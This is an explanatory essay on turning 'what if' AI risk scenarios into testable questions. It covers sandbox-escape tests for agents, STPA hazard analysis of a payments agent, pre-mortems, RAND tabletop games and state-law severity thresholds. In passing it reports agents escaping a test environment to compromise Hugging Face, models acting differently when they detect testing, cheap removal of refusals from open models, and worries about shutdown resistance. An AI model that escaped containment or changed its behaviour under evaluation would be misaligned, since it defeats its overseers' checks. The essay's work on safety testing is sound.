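# Turning "what if" scenarios about current AI systems into testable safety questions

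## What makes a "what if" question about AI testable

People who work on AI safety often describe a possible failure as a scenario, a sequence of events by which an AI system could cause harm, without claiming that it will happen. Companies, governments and researchers use scenarios to decide what to prepare for, but a scenario alone gives them nothing to check. Two people can read the same scenario and still disagree years later about whether it deserves attention. A testable question is much narrower because it specifies the system, the conditions, what someone would observe, the threshold and the date, so that people who disagree about the risk would still agree on the answer.

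A common worry about AI is that an agent will get out of its test environment. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed-off set of computers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents left their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But asking "what if an agent gets out?" is close to useless, because agents have already done so, and "gets out" could mean anything from one stray web request to a model copying itself onto rented servers.

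### Rewriting the worry

The first step is to specify the system, since "an AI agent" could mean any of thousands of products. The question has to cover the tools and safeguards as well as the model, because a model with a command line and the same model without one are, for safety purposes, two different systems. For example, if a developer plans to release a model called M in December, the question could be "Will M, with a command line and its usual safeguards on, get out of its test environment?"

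The answer still depends on the environment. An agent in a perfectly sealed sandbox will stay there, so the test can't show whether it would leave if it could. The testers therefore fix the conditions: they give M the same computer-security exercise 200 times, list the five machines it may contact, and leave one known weakness in the sandbox. They don't mention the weakness, because telling M to look for a way out would test its ability rather than its propensity, which is how often a model does something when it has the chance.

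"Gets out" must also be defined as something a log can record, such as a connection from the sandbox to a machine that is not on the list. The question is easier to settle if its writer leaves out motive, because such a connection would not establish that M was trying to escape. M might have followed a badly configured link. The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) recalled a question about whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters answered a different question, whether Israel had killed Arafat. The best ones listed the various ways polonium could have got there, which raised their estimates, and by Tetlock's account the investigators did find it.

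Suppose the developer sets the threshold for a "yes" at one outside connection in 200 runs. If M gets out with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no escape is (1 − *p*)^200, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. So 200 clean runs rule out escape rates above roughly 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence, but don't rule out lower rates. If customers start M ten thousand times a day, and each run offers a similar opening, a 1.5% rate means 150 escapes a day, so the developer may well want a stricter test.

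Last come the date and the decision. Here the developer must choose on 1 December whether M may have open internet access, so it needs the result by 30 November. The full question now reads:

> Will M connect at least once to a machine outside the permitted list in 200 runs of the security exercise, finished by 30 November 2026, with its command line and usual safeguards on and one known weakness in the sandbox? If so, M will launch without open internet access.

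There is a philosophical argument for including that final sentence. Good's Theorem holds that it is always rational to gather reliable information before a decision if the information is free. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that this may be false, and that the better advice is to "make your act depend on the answer to a question". The 200 runs would be a formality if the developer would launch M with open access whatever the logs showed.

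The finished question covers only a small part of the original worry, which included models that copy themselves, agents that cooperate, and harm to people outside the company. A single scenario will usually need several questions, and some parts of it may never fit into any.

### Scenarios, forecasts and tests

A scenario describes what could happen, a forecast gives the probability that it will, and a test shows what a system does now. People easily confuse the three. Seeing M get out in 3 of 200 test runs doesn't show that anyone will suffer harm in 2027, and a 20% forecast of that harm isn't a measurement of M. Forecasts can later be checked against what happened. The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener included technology forecasts in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, and about half a century later Muehlhauser (2016) checked some of them in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts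 from "The Year 2000"*. A scenario can't be checked that way if its author claimed only that it was possible.

Scenario planners have mostly regarded that as a strength. Kahn developed the method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, to show the US Air Force different paths to nuclear war. *The Use of Scenarios*, a Hudson Institute text by Kahn and Wiener, describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that is "not used as a predictive device". Pierre Wack made the method famous at the oil company Shell. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts often work because the world often stays the same, but fail at the big shifts, when managers need them most. His team wrote plausible stories and declined to attach probabilities to them. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, collects the usual reasons for leaving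 probabilities out: numbers suggest a precision that nobody has, the least likely scenario sometimes deserves the most attention, and a team can agree that a story is plausible but rarely on how probable it is. Some planners did use them. General Electric's planners put intuitive probabilities on their scenarios, and Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, describe an American approach that came to assign likelihoods routinely. Wack also used probabilities to show that one comfortable scenario was very unlikely. He cited an estimate by Shell's exploration staff that gave a 30% chance of finding enough oil in any one province, and only a very small chance of finding it in all of them.

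Refusing to assign probabilities to scenarios becomes hard when time and staff run short. Tetlock said that nobody can have a contingency plan for everything: "you have to prioritize and prioritize means probabilities." Millett, who had worked on more than a hundred scenario projects, observed that planners and executives without probabilities drift towards the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to reflect company culture and wishful thinking. Later work tries to combine scenarios with forecasting. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a procedure by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, has planners break each scenario into the forces that drive it, look for early signals of those forces, and turn the signals into questions that forecasters can answer.

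Forecasts about AI warrant some caution. Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, points to a 2019 Metaculus tournament on AI progress in which, by one analysis, the crowd only narrowly beat chance. A separate analysis of other AI questions found better results, but its authors agreed that such questions tend to be harder than most. These results are old and provide little evidence about today's forecasters. Still, relying on a forecast seems unwise where an experiment can answer the question.

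### Waiting, experiment and exercise

Experiments cannot answer every question, however. The worry about escaping agents raises questions about the world, about a model, and about people and institutions, and each kind needs its own method.

A question about the world can be settled by waiting. One example is whether, between 1 January and 30 June 2027, at least three organisations will confirm that an AI agent under test at a developer got into their computers without permission. The forecasting tournament that Tetlock's team won used questions of this type. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes one about whether any violent incident in the South China Sea during 2013 would kill at least one person. That question specifies the place, the year and the number of deaths, but someone still has to write resolution criteria, the rules that decide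 what counts as a violent incident. The organisers generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and they picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Forecasters can give a probability immediately, which is useful to anyone who must act before the answer is known. The weak point in the AI question is the word "confirm", because a break-in that the victim never notices, or prefers to keep quiet, counts as if it had not happened.

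An experiment settles the question about model M's 200 runs, perhaps within days. The result holds only for that version of M with those tools, so a software update in January could make it obsolete. Evaluation awareness is also a problem, because M may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use.

Suppose M does escape, at two o'clock on a Sunday morning. Would the developer's staff stop it in time? Answering this takes an exercise rather than more sandbox runs, because the question is about people and institutions. A testable version is whether, in an unannounced drill before 30 November, the on-call staff, given the alerts that a real escape would set off, will shut down every copy of M within 30 minutes. A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through their response to an unfolding scenario, costs less and can reveal that nobody knows who has the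 authority to shut M down. But it is easier to say you would shut M down than to do it, and even a full drill yields only one observation of one team on one night.

A good answer of one sort does not make up for a missing answer of another. For example, a developer that has completed 200 clean runs but never held a drill has some evidence about M but very little about how its night shift would respond.

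### Urgency

A question is more urgent the less time is left for its answer to change a decision. Urgency is separate from how bad the harm would be and how soon it would come. For example, if a company is about to publish a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, a question about misuse five years from now may be urgent this week, because nobody can recall the files afterwards.

Sometimes the deadline is explicit. Under a voluntary White House framework, the US government can get up to 30 days of early access to new AI models, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Suppose officials want to run the escape test on M in that window and can manage 30 runs a day. If all 900 runs are clean, they can rule out escape rates above about 0.33%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take around 3,000 clean runs, or 100 days, so they couldn't finish before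 the window closed.

More computers would shorten the runs, but they would save less of the time people spend designing the exercise, reading the logs and arguing over whether a borderline connection counts. Automation is starting to help with some of this work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe writing and settling forecasting questions as laborious, and present a system built on language models that does both at scale. Officials still have to work out which decision they face, and a team in a hurry will be inclined to measure whatever is easiest to measure. The best defence is probably to set the threshold before the first run, based on what the decision needs, and to admit then if there is too little time to test against it.

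Planners can also misjudge the deadline. In its 1972 scenarios, Shell expected an oil supply disruption in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, so Shell had much less time to prepare than it thought.

### The insiders' forecast of October 2026

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article published on 9 October 2026, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet connections, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they believe a major event will come within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027.

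This is opinion, and readers have little to judge it by. The insiders are anonymous, Curi gives neither their number nor any probabilities, and "major event" is not defined. The insiders also have a stake, because the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress and the companies want to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's exercises cover a range of scenarios that it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched".

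As it stands, the disagreement cannot be settled, because "major event" is not defined. Curi also describes a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. If that counts as a major event, the insiders' forecast had come true before they made it. A question that both sides could assign a probability to might be whether, by 9 October 2027, a cyberattack in which AI agents carried out most of the steps will cut off banking, internet, power or water for at least 100,000 people for a day or more, according to the national cybersecurity agency of the affected country. The answer, or a decent forecast of it, could help a water company decide this winter whether to pay for manual backup controls.

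Evidence can help show whether people can do this for AI scenarios in general, and soon enough to matter. The answer would be yes if separate teams, starting from the same scenario, wrote questions whose answers they all accepted, got those answers before the deadline, and could point to decisions that changed as a result. The questions would also need to stay close to the original concern. For example, a team that reviewed the escape scenario in the spring of 2026 should have asked about the kind of thing OpenAI's agents did that summer.

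Turning "what if" scenarios into testable questions would fail if the questions people managed to settle were not the ones that worried them, or if the answers regularly came after the release. It would also fail if good answers arrived on time but changed nothing, and there is a precedent at Shell. Managers there sat through unusually long presentations of the 1972 scenarios and seemed to appreciate them, but Wack found that in the following months no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard.

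## Hazard analysis, pre-mortems and tabletop games as sources of scenarios

When a group lists what could go wrong with an AI system, the first person to speak often decides what everyone else talks about. If she has just read about the agents that got into Hugging Face, the group spends the morning on break-ins, and nobody asks what would happen if the agent that pays the company's suppliers paid one of them twice. Millett saw planners drift towards the scenarios that interested them, and this drift does more damage if the list held only interesting scenarios to begin with. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a related difficulty, called the Lucretius problem, in which people tend to expect only the kinds of harm they have already seen.

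Other fields have decades of experience in generating failure scenarios. Engineers who design aircraft and chemical plants use hazard analysis to search step by step for ways a system can become unsafe. Project teams hold pre-mortems, in which they assume the project has failed and explain why. Governments and armies play tabletop games in which they act out a crisis. Which method suits an AI scenario depends mainly on what people already know. Hazard analysis requires a system that someone can diagram, but a pre-mortem can start from just a bad outcome. A tabletop game is most useful when people are unsure how those who have to respond would act.

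### Hazard analysis of a payments agent

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for industries where accidents can kill people. The method is based on the idea that a controller, such as a pilot or a thermostat, has to keep a system within safe limits, and that accidents happen when this control fails. Control can fail even when every part works.

Suppose a manufacturer lets an AI agent send payments from its bank account. The agent reads invoices from an inbox, checks them against the company's orders and sends instructions to the bank. A finance manager must approve any payment above €10,000, and the agent sends her a summary every evening.

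The analysts begin with the losses, the outcomes the company wants to prevent. Here the company could lose money, or a supplier could go unpaid and stop delivering. The analysts then list the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. One is that the bank holds an instruction to pay someone money the company does not owe them. Another is that a debt is overdue and the bank has no instruction to pay it. "The agent goes rogue" would not work as a hazard, because nobody could check whether the system was in that state.

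Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The manager sets the agent's limits, approves large payments and can suspend the agent. The agent orders the bank to make or cancel payments. The bank sends confirmations to the agent, and the agent sends the summary to the manager. The diagram shows a weakness in this arrangement, because everything the manager knows about payments under €10,000 comes from the agent. If the agent pays the wrong account and doesn't notice, the summary she receives will contain the same mistake.

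The third step is to look for ways each order in the diagram could be unsafe. STPA has four categories for this, and the table applies them to one order from the agent and one from the manager.

| How the order is unsafe | Agent orders a payment | Manager suspends the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A genuine invoice passes its due date | The agent is paying a fraudster and she does nothing |
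| Wrongly given | The money goes to an account that isn't the supplier's | She suspends it when nobody else can pay the suppliers |
| Badly timed | The agent pays again before the bank has confirmed the first payment | She suspends it after the day's instructions have reached the bank |
| Wrong duration | A monthly payment continues after the contract has ended | She lets it restart before anyone has fixed the fault |

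Duration matters only for orders that stay in force for a while, so the agent's entry in the last row is a monthly payment rather than a single transfer, which is over as soon as it happens.

The last step is to find causes. Take the agent that pays again too early. It sends an instruction to pay an invoice, but the bank is busy and takes 25 minutes to confirm. The agent's rule is to resend the instruction whenever ten minutes pass without a confirmation, and its records still list the invoice as unpaid. By the time the confirmation arrives, the agent has sent three instructions and the supplier has been paid three times. Although the bank did its job and the agent followed its rule, nobody had considered how a slow confirmation and a short retry interval could combine to cause duplicate payments.

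Payment to the wrong account has a different kind of cause. A fraudster gets into a supplier's email and sends the company new bank details. The supplier's next twelve invoices are genuine, match the company's orders and are for €9,500 each. None needs the manager's approval, so €114,000 goes to the fraudster, and the company still owes the supplier that amount.

Analysts also look for correctly given orders that have no effect. If the manager suspends the agent, the agent stops sending instructions, but 40 earlier ones may be waiting at the bank, which will carry them out.

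Suppose the company must decide on 1 February 2027 whether to let the agent run without a person approving every payment. These causes lead to three questions:

> Will the agent send more than one instruction for any invoice during 500 test payments, finished by 22 January, in which the test bank delays every confirmation by 30 minutes?

> In 300 test runs finished by 22 January, each with an email from a supplier's real address giving new bank details, will the agent pay the new account at least once before a person has phoned the supplier?

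> In an unannounced drill held by 22 January, with 40 test payments waiting at the bank, will the finance manager stop all 40 within 15 minutes of hearing that the agent is paying a fraudster?

If the agent pays twice or pays the new account, a person will keep approving every payment. If the manager cannot stop the queue, the company will delay the change until the bank gives her a way to freeze the account.

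A discussion of "what if the AI steals our money?" probably wouldn't have led to the test with slow confirmations. The steps also record the reason for the test. If somebody later asks why the testers are spending a week on slow confirmations, they can trace the test back to the double payment, and from there to the money the company might lose. This record helps with the problem, described in the opening section, of people settling questions that are somewhat removed from their original worry.

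The drawback is that STPA produces many scenarios. The diagram has five orders, so a full table has 20 entries, and an analyst who finds three causes for each will have 60 scenarios. STPA doesn't assign them probabilities, so the company still has to decide which ones to spend time on.

### What the older methods catch

Failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military introduced in the 1940s, examines a system's parts instead of its orders. For each part, analysts list the ways it can fail and what would follow, and they usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. For the payments agent, this would catch a dropped connection to the bank, or a misread invoice that turns €1,000 into €10,000. It would probably miss the triple payment, because no part failed.

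Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team takes each flow in a design and applies guide words to it, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late". Applying "late" to the bank's confirmations would lead the team to the triple payment. But the team looks for departures from what the designers intended, so the method is weaker when the intended design is itself flawed, as with the €10,000 limit, which worked as planned but let twelve payments of €9,500 go to a fraudster.

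The structured what-if technique is the closest of these to an ordinary discussion. A facilitator takes a mixed group through a list of prompts, and the members answer with sentences that begin "what if". It takes hours, while a full HAZOP can take weeks, so it is useful when a decision is due soon. But its results depend on who takes part. If nobody in the group knows how the bank works, they may not realise that payments continue after the agent stops. A small company would probably do well to spend an afternoon on what-if prompts and then use STPA on the orders that move money.

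### From payments to loss of control

The payments agent is an easy case because everyone agrees on what it is for and who is in charge of it. "Loss of control" is much vaguer. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) collects several definitions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, uses a stricter definition in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. An agent that ignored a shutdown order for ten minutes might meet the EU's definition but not the Safety Report's.

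Barrett and colleagues avoid this problem by using STAMP, the theory of accidents behind STPA. In STAMP, a system is out of control whenever it has left its safe limits, and someone has to state those limits beforehand. By that standard, the triple payment was a small loss of control. This definition covers far more than an AI takeover, but analysts can check whether a system has left the stated limits.

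The study, released in December 2025, mainly contributes a set of prompts for the last step of STPA, where an analyst has to know how AI systems go wrong in order to think of causes. The prompts follow the control loop, covering how the controller makes decisions, its process model (its picture of what it controls), the controlled process itself, the sensors and actuators that connect the two, and delays. In the payments example, the agent's record of an unpaid invoice was part of its process model, and the slow confirmation put that record out of date. The study also describes how gradual wear in a control system can end in a loss of control, and works through the example of an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

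Barrett and colleagues say they covered only one simple kind of control loop, and only in systems already in operation. They haven't yet fully dealt with several agents working together, systems that change their own training, controllers that are part human and part AI, or systems with no single controller. The project excluded alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. They also leave open whether the framework would apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide range of mental tasks.

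Because of these omissions, a team that used this framework to review the escape scenario in the spring of 2026 would have had good prompts for a single agent leaving its sandbox, but much less help with agents acting together. That gap matters because a group of agents compromised Hugging Face that summer. The intelligence agency example shows that analysts can use the prompts. Testing whether the prompts help people find hazards that others miss would take an experiment in which two groups of analysts, one with the prompts and one without, review the same system, followed by a count of the hazards each group found.

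In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) give the most thorough advice on choosing between methods. They started from an international standard on risk assessment and picked ten techniques that AI companies could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They dropped techniques originally designed to assess hardware reliability. Neither failure mode and effects analysis nor HAZOP is among the ten, although they note that other researchers had already tried both on AI.

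They gave their highest rating, "strongly recommended", to three techniques: risk typologies and taxonomies, which sort possible harms into categories and so help people notice what is missing; the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements, mostly forecasts; and the risk matrix, a grid that compares risks by likelihood and consequence. Scenario analysis and the fishbone method, in which a team starts with a risk and works back to its sources by repeatedly asking "why?", got the middle rating. STPA got the lowest, "encouraged".

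That ranking is not a good reason to avoid STPA, because the ratings are judgements about how well each technique suits rare catastrophes, not results from a trial of how many hazards each one finds. Delphi and risk matrices are also mainly ways of judging risks that somebody has already thought of, so they compete with STPA less than the ratings suggest. Koessler and Schuett's advice is more useful than the ranking. They recommend that companies use several techniques together, test their models for dangerous capabilities as well, and set up procedures so that the results affect decisions. In a survey they cite of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 98% already agreed that companies should assess risks before deploying a model.

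### Starting from the failure

A pre-mortem takes much less preparation than any of these. The project leader tells the team that a year has passed and the project has failed badly. Each person silently writes down reasons for the failure for a few minutes, and then they read them out in turn. Writing in silence stops the first speaker from setting the agenda. Junior employees also find it easier to voice a doubt when everyone has to.

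At the company with the payments agent, the leader might say that it is February 2028 and the agent has cost the company two million euros. One person may write that the finance manager was on holiday, and another that the staff who used to check invoices had left and nobody remembered how to do it. STPA could also have led to these causes, but only if the analysts had included holidays and departures in the diagram.

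The experimental support for pre-mortems comes partly from work on prospective hindsight, which means looking back on an imagined event as if it had already happened. In *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) asked people to explain events that were either certain or merely possible, and set in either the past or the future. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when the event was presented as certain. Whether it was set in the past or the future made little difference. So the useful part of the pre-mortem instruction is mostly telling people to treat the failure as certain, and the imagined date adds little.

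The 1989 experiments on prospective hindsight measured how many reasons people gave and of what kind, but not whether the reasons were correct. Gary Klein, the psychologist who made pre-mortems popular, therefore overstated the result in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) when he wrote that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later had students assess a plan for a flu epidemic on a university campus, and a pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. This is encouraging if people start out overconfident, but it doesn't show that the students had found the plan's real weaknesses. A longer list of reasons is still useful to someone collecting scenarios to test, even if some are wrong, because the tests can rule those out.

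### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

On 15 October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem on a much larger scale, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by the computer scientist Stephen Casper and colleagues. It starts from such an attack and examines what current evidence suggests about the mistakes that AI developers, model distributors and governments could make, over the whole life of a model, that would lead to it. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack by cyber, biological or chemical means may occur, and with two hypothetical scenarios.

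In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper explained that he and his co-authors count a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. They took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. This definition is a big improvement on the undefined "major event" that AI company insiders were predicting the same month, although people might still argue about how much of an attack to attribute to the AI.

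Casper expects the attack to involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, or a poorly safeguarded closed model, which stays on the developer's computers. A developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations and ban suspicious users, and Casper thinks these measures work well in combination. Open models are harder to protect. He estimates that training away their refusals costs at most a few thousand dollars, and says that a search of Hugging Face turns up 15,000 models whose refusals users have already removed. He also thinks open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, so he expects that an open model could match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

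The claim about the two kinds of model is weaker than it sounds, because together they include every model except closed ones with good safeguards. And after an attack through a closed model, most people would conclude that its safeguards had been poor, since they had just failed. To make the prediction a real test, someone would have to rate the safeguards of each leading model and publish the ratings now, before any attack happens.

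Timing is a more serious difficulty. Nobody can check a prediction about how the first major attack will happen until it has happened, which is too late to prevent it. The answer could still help prevent a second attack, which Casper gives as one of the aims. But the reasoning also contains claims that people can check sooner. For example, they can check in January 2027 whether an open model matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a named set of hacking tasks by 31 December 2026. A hospital could use the answer when deciding how fast to replace its old software.

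A pre-mortem also can't give the probability of the event it explains, because it begins by assuming the event. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that something will happen eventually, and that there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", but he bases this on his reading of the trends, not on a pre-mortem. He is less sure about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research and there have been no major incidents, though he mentions an attack in India in which people had consulted AI models about poisons such as ricin. Psychologists have also found that people who explain how an imagined event came about tend to find it more likely afterwards, so anyone who wants a probability for such an attack should ask for it before handing out the scenarios.

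### RAND's games

Hazard analysis and pre-mortems produce scenarios about how things go wrong, while a tabletop exercise starts after something has gone wrong. Typically, a facilitator gives each player a role, such as energy minister, and reads out the opening situation. As the players discuss what to do, the facilitator occasionally adds news, perhaps that a second power station has gone down, and they have to decide again with incomplete information. Afterwards, the organisers write up where the players agreed, where they got stuck and what they wished they'd had.

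Since June 2025 RAND has run games like this about AI on a platform called Infinite Potential. The larger of two sets, which ended in February 2026, comprises 26 games, each using one of five scenarios. Two scenarios are about energy, one in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula. The other three are titled Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. In all five, advances in AGI outpace governance, and the players must devise both an immediate and a longer-term response. The players were preparing for a period in which public legitimacy and the economy might collapse along with technical control over AI.

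From the 26 games, RAND collected the problems, capabilities and playbooks that the players thought would matter. A playbook here is a plan that officials agree on in advance for a particular kind of crisis. The results are therefore closer to a survey of informed people under pressure than to a measurement. If players in a game about European energy say they need a playbook for cutting AI systems off from the grid, that is good evidence that they didn't know of one. Somebody would still have to check whether one exists and whether it would work.

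The smaller set of games produced more specific results. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on Societal Warfare covers seven two-hour games played between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, acted as American policymakers. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI, over both lost jobs and safety, and then physically attacks AI infrastructure.

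The players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart, and could not settle on who was responsible and how to respond within a useful time. Coordination between levels of government was also weak. State and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear lines to federal agencies or much understanding of the AI systems involved. RAND also concluded that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate, and that the United States and its allies lack ways to attribute and respond to such campaigns together.

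A tabletop game can reveal gaps of this sort, such as two agencies each thinking the other is in charge, without a real attack. People who have read the same emergency plan many times may notice such a gap only when they have to use the plan. But seven games in which China attacks are not evidence that a Chinese attack is more likely, because the attack was in the script every time. The games also provide no evidence about how AI models behave, because the scenario's writers decide what the AI system does. Finding out whether a real agent would resist a shutdown requires tests on models.

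### How much of the result is in the script

Some people would argue that the players' reactions reflect the script too, and they are largely right. If the writers invent a crisis that moves faster than government, the players will report that government is too slow. All 26 games began from the premise that AGI had outpaced governance, so a finding that governance lagged behind would only repeat that premise.

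The objection applies more strongly to some findings than to others. According to RAND, the Societal Warfare players found that hostile messages succeeded because the targeted public already distrusted government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. But the players were acting as policymakers, and no members of the public read the messages. The messages' success was part of the scenario, and the players drew on their general knowledge to explain it. Their explanation may well be correct, but an experiment with real readers would be much better evidence.

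Slow attribution is a harder case because the players really did struggle to decide, but the writers had made the situation confusing. Repeating the game with seven groups makes it less likely that one indecisive group explains the result, but every group worked from a version of the same confusing story. A better check would be for RAND to give half the groups a version in which the campaign is entirely domestic, with evidence to match. If both halves blamed China equally often, their answers would reflect their expectations more than the evidence. If they mostly reached the right answer but took a day to do so, the problem would be slowness.

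The objection is weakest against findings about authority. If the players cannot say which official may order a data centre to shut down, a lawyer can check afterwards whether the law names one, and the answer doesn't depend on the game's script.

### A response question with a time limit

Most game reports end with recommendations, and those of the Societal Warfare games include better coordination between federal and state officials and faster sharing of information. Few people would object to these, but a government can agree with them for years without anybody being able to say whether it has carried them out. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) traces this problem to a missing step, arguing that governments make little use of the many AI scenarios available because nobody turns them into statements of what a government must be able to do. It gives reporting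 laws as an example. California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Both laws depend on whoever receives a report being able to work out who or what was responsible, contain the damage and repair it.

The gap between state and federal officials is a good place to supply that step, because a drill can measure it. In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, so a question could be:

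> In an unannounced drill held by 30 April 2027, after a mock report that AI agents have cut the power to two hospitals, will the duty officer at California's Office of Emergency Services speak within two hours to a federal official with the authority to send technical help?

The phone log would show when the call took place. Lawyers should agree before the drill on which federal officials have the authority, to avoid a dispute afterwards. The two-hour limit should be based on how long hospitals' backup generators last and how long technical help needs to arrive. If the officer spends the two hours being transferred from one office to another, the date leaves time to pay for a shared duty desk in the state budget that begins in July.

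## Which scenarios to review first

The manufacturer with the payments agent could finish its hazard analysis with 60 scenarios and have time to test only four before February. A government that collects scenarios from games and pre-mortems will have a longer list but probably not many more testers. If the people choosing what to test don't write down their reasons, they tend to pick the most recent or most vivid scenarios.

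Severity is a reason to review a scenario early, but it needs to be weighed against likelihood. Otherwise, almost any scenario about AI would go to the top of the list if its author added an ending in which everyone dies. Carpenter and colleagues note that a regulator who assigned an infinite loss to one imagined event could decide that the risks of AI outweigh any benefit. Permanence also deserves some separate consideration, because a bank can sometimes reverse a wrong payment, while nobody can recall the weights of a published model.

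A sensible first question about likelihood is whether today's systems could already cause the harm. If they could, testers can begin this week. But the answer goes out of date quickly. If Casper is right that open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, open models may be able to carry out a hacking scenario in May that they couldn't in November. It makes sense to schedule a second review of such a scenario rather than discard it.

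An upcoming decision is a good reason to review a scenario now, but it doesn't make a trivial scenario important. Ranking scenarios by deadline also gives some power over the list to whoever sets the deadlines. A developer that announces its launches two weeks ahead will always be at the front of the queue if the test fits in that time. But if the test takes three weeks, no one will be able to finish it before launch.

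Near misses are good evidence that the early steps of a scenario can happen, as the break-in at Hugging Face was for escaping agents. But a list made up only of near misses leaves out scenarios that haven't yet come close to happening, and many people will already be studying any incident that has been in the news. This is a reason to favour neglected scenarios, where the first team to look will probably learn more than the tenth. Some scenarios are neglected because they are silly, though, and real neglect is hard to spot. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, caution that the areas where they list few problems may be too poorly understood for anyone to identify the problems. Similarly, a scenario list might have 40 entries on hacking and only two on agents that work together because the second topic is poorly understood.

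The last reason to review a scenario first, and the most tempting, is that it is easy to test. Running 500 test payments takes little effort, and a clean result lets the team move on. Ease of testing is a good way to choose between two scenarios that matter about equally, but a poor basis for almost any other choice.

### The severity floor in US law

Severity is the only criterion that US lawmakers have quantified. California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These definitions come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text.

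New York's amended RAISE Act has the same floor. The New York State Senate's bill text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds that a fall in the value of equity, such as a company's shares, does not count as damage. Illinois has also passed a law, and both states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027. A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

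The number 50 is a convention rather than a result derived from a theory of catastrophe. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the floor as more than 100 people, and a separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, sets the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion. A shared number is still useful because two teams that use it will at least exclude the same scenarios.

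The floor is only one part of the definition. Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so an accident that badly burns 51 people and kills none would pass the floor. All the harm must come from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. So if a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack that blacks out a city, the damage could pass a billion dollars and the attack would still seem to fall outside the definition. For ranking scenarios, it would be better to use the numbers without the list of conduct.

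A floor also can't rank scenarios, because one with 60 injuries and one with 60,000 deaths both exceed it. It suits a state better than a company, since most manufacturers would go bankrupt long before losing a billion dollars.

### Dark Speculation

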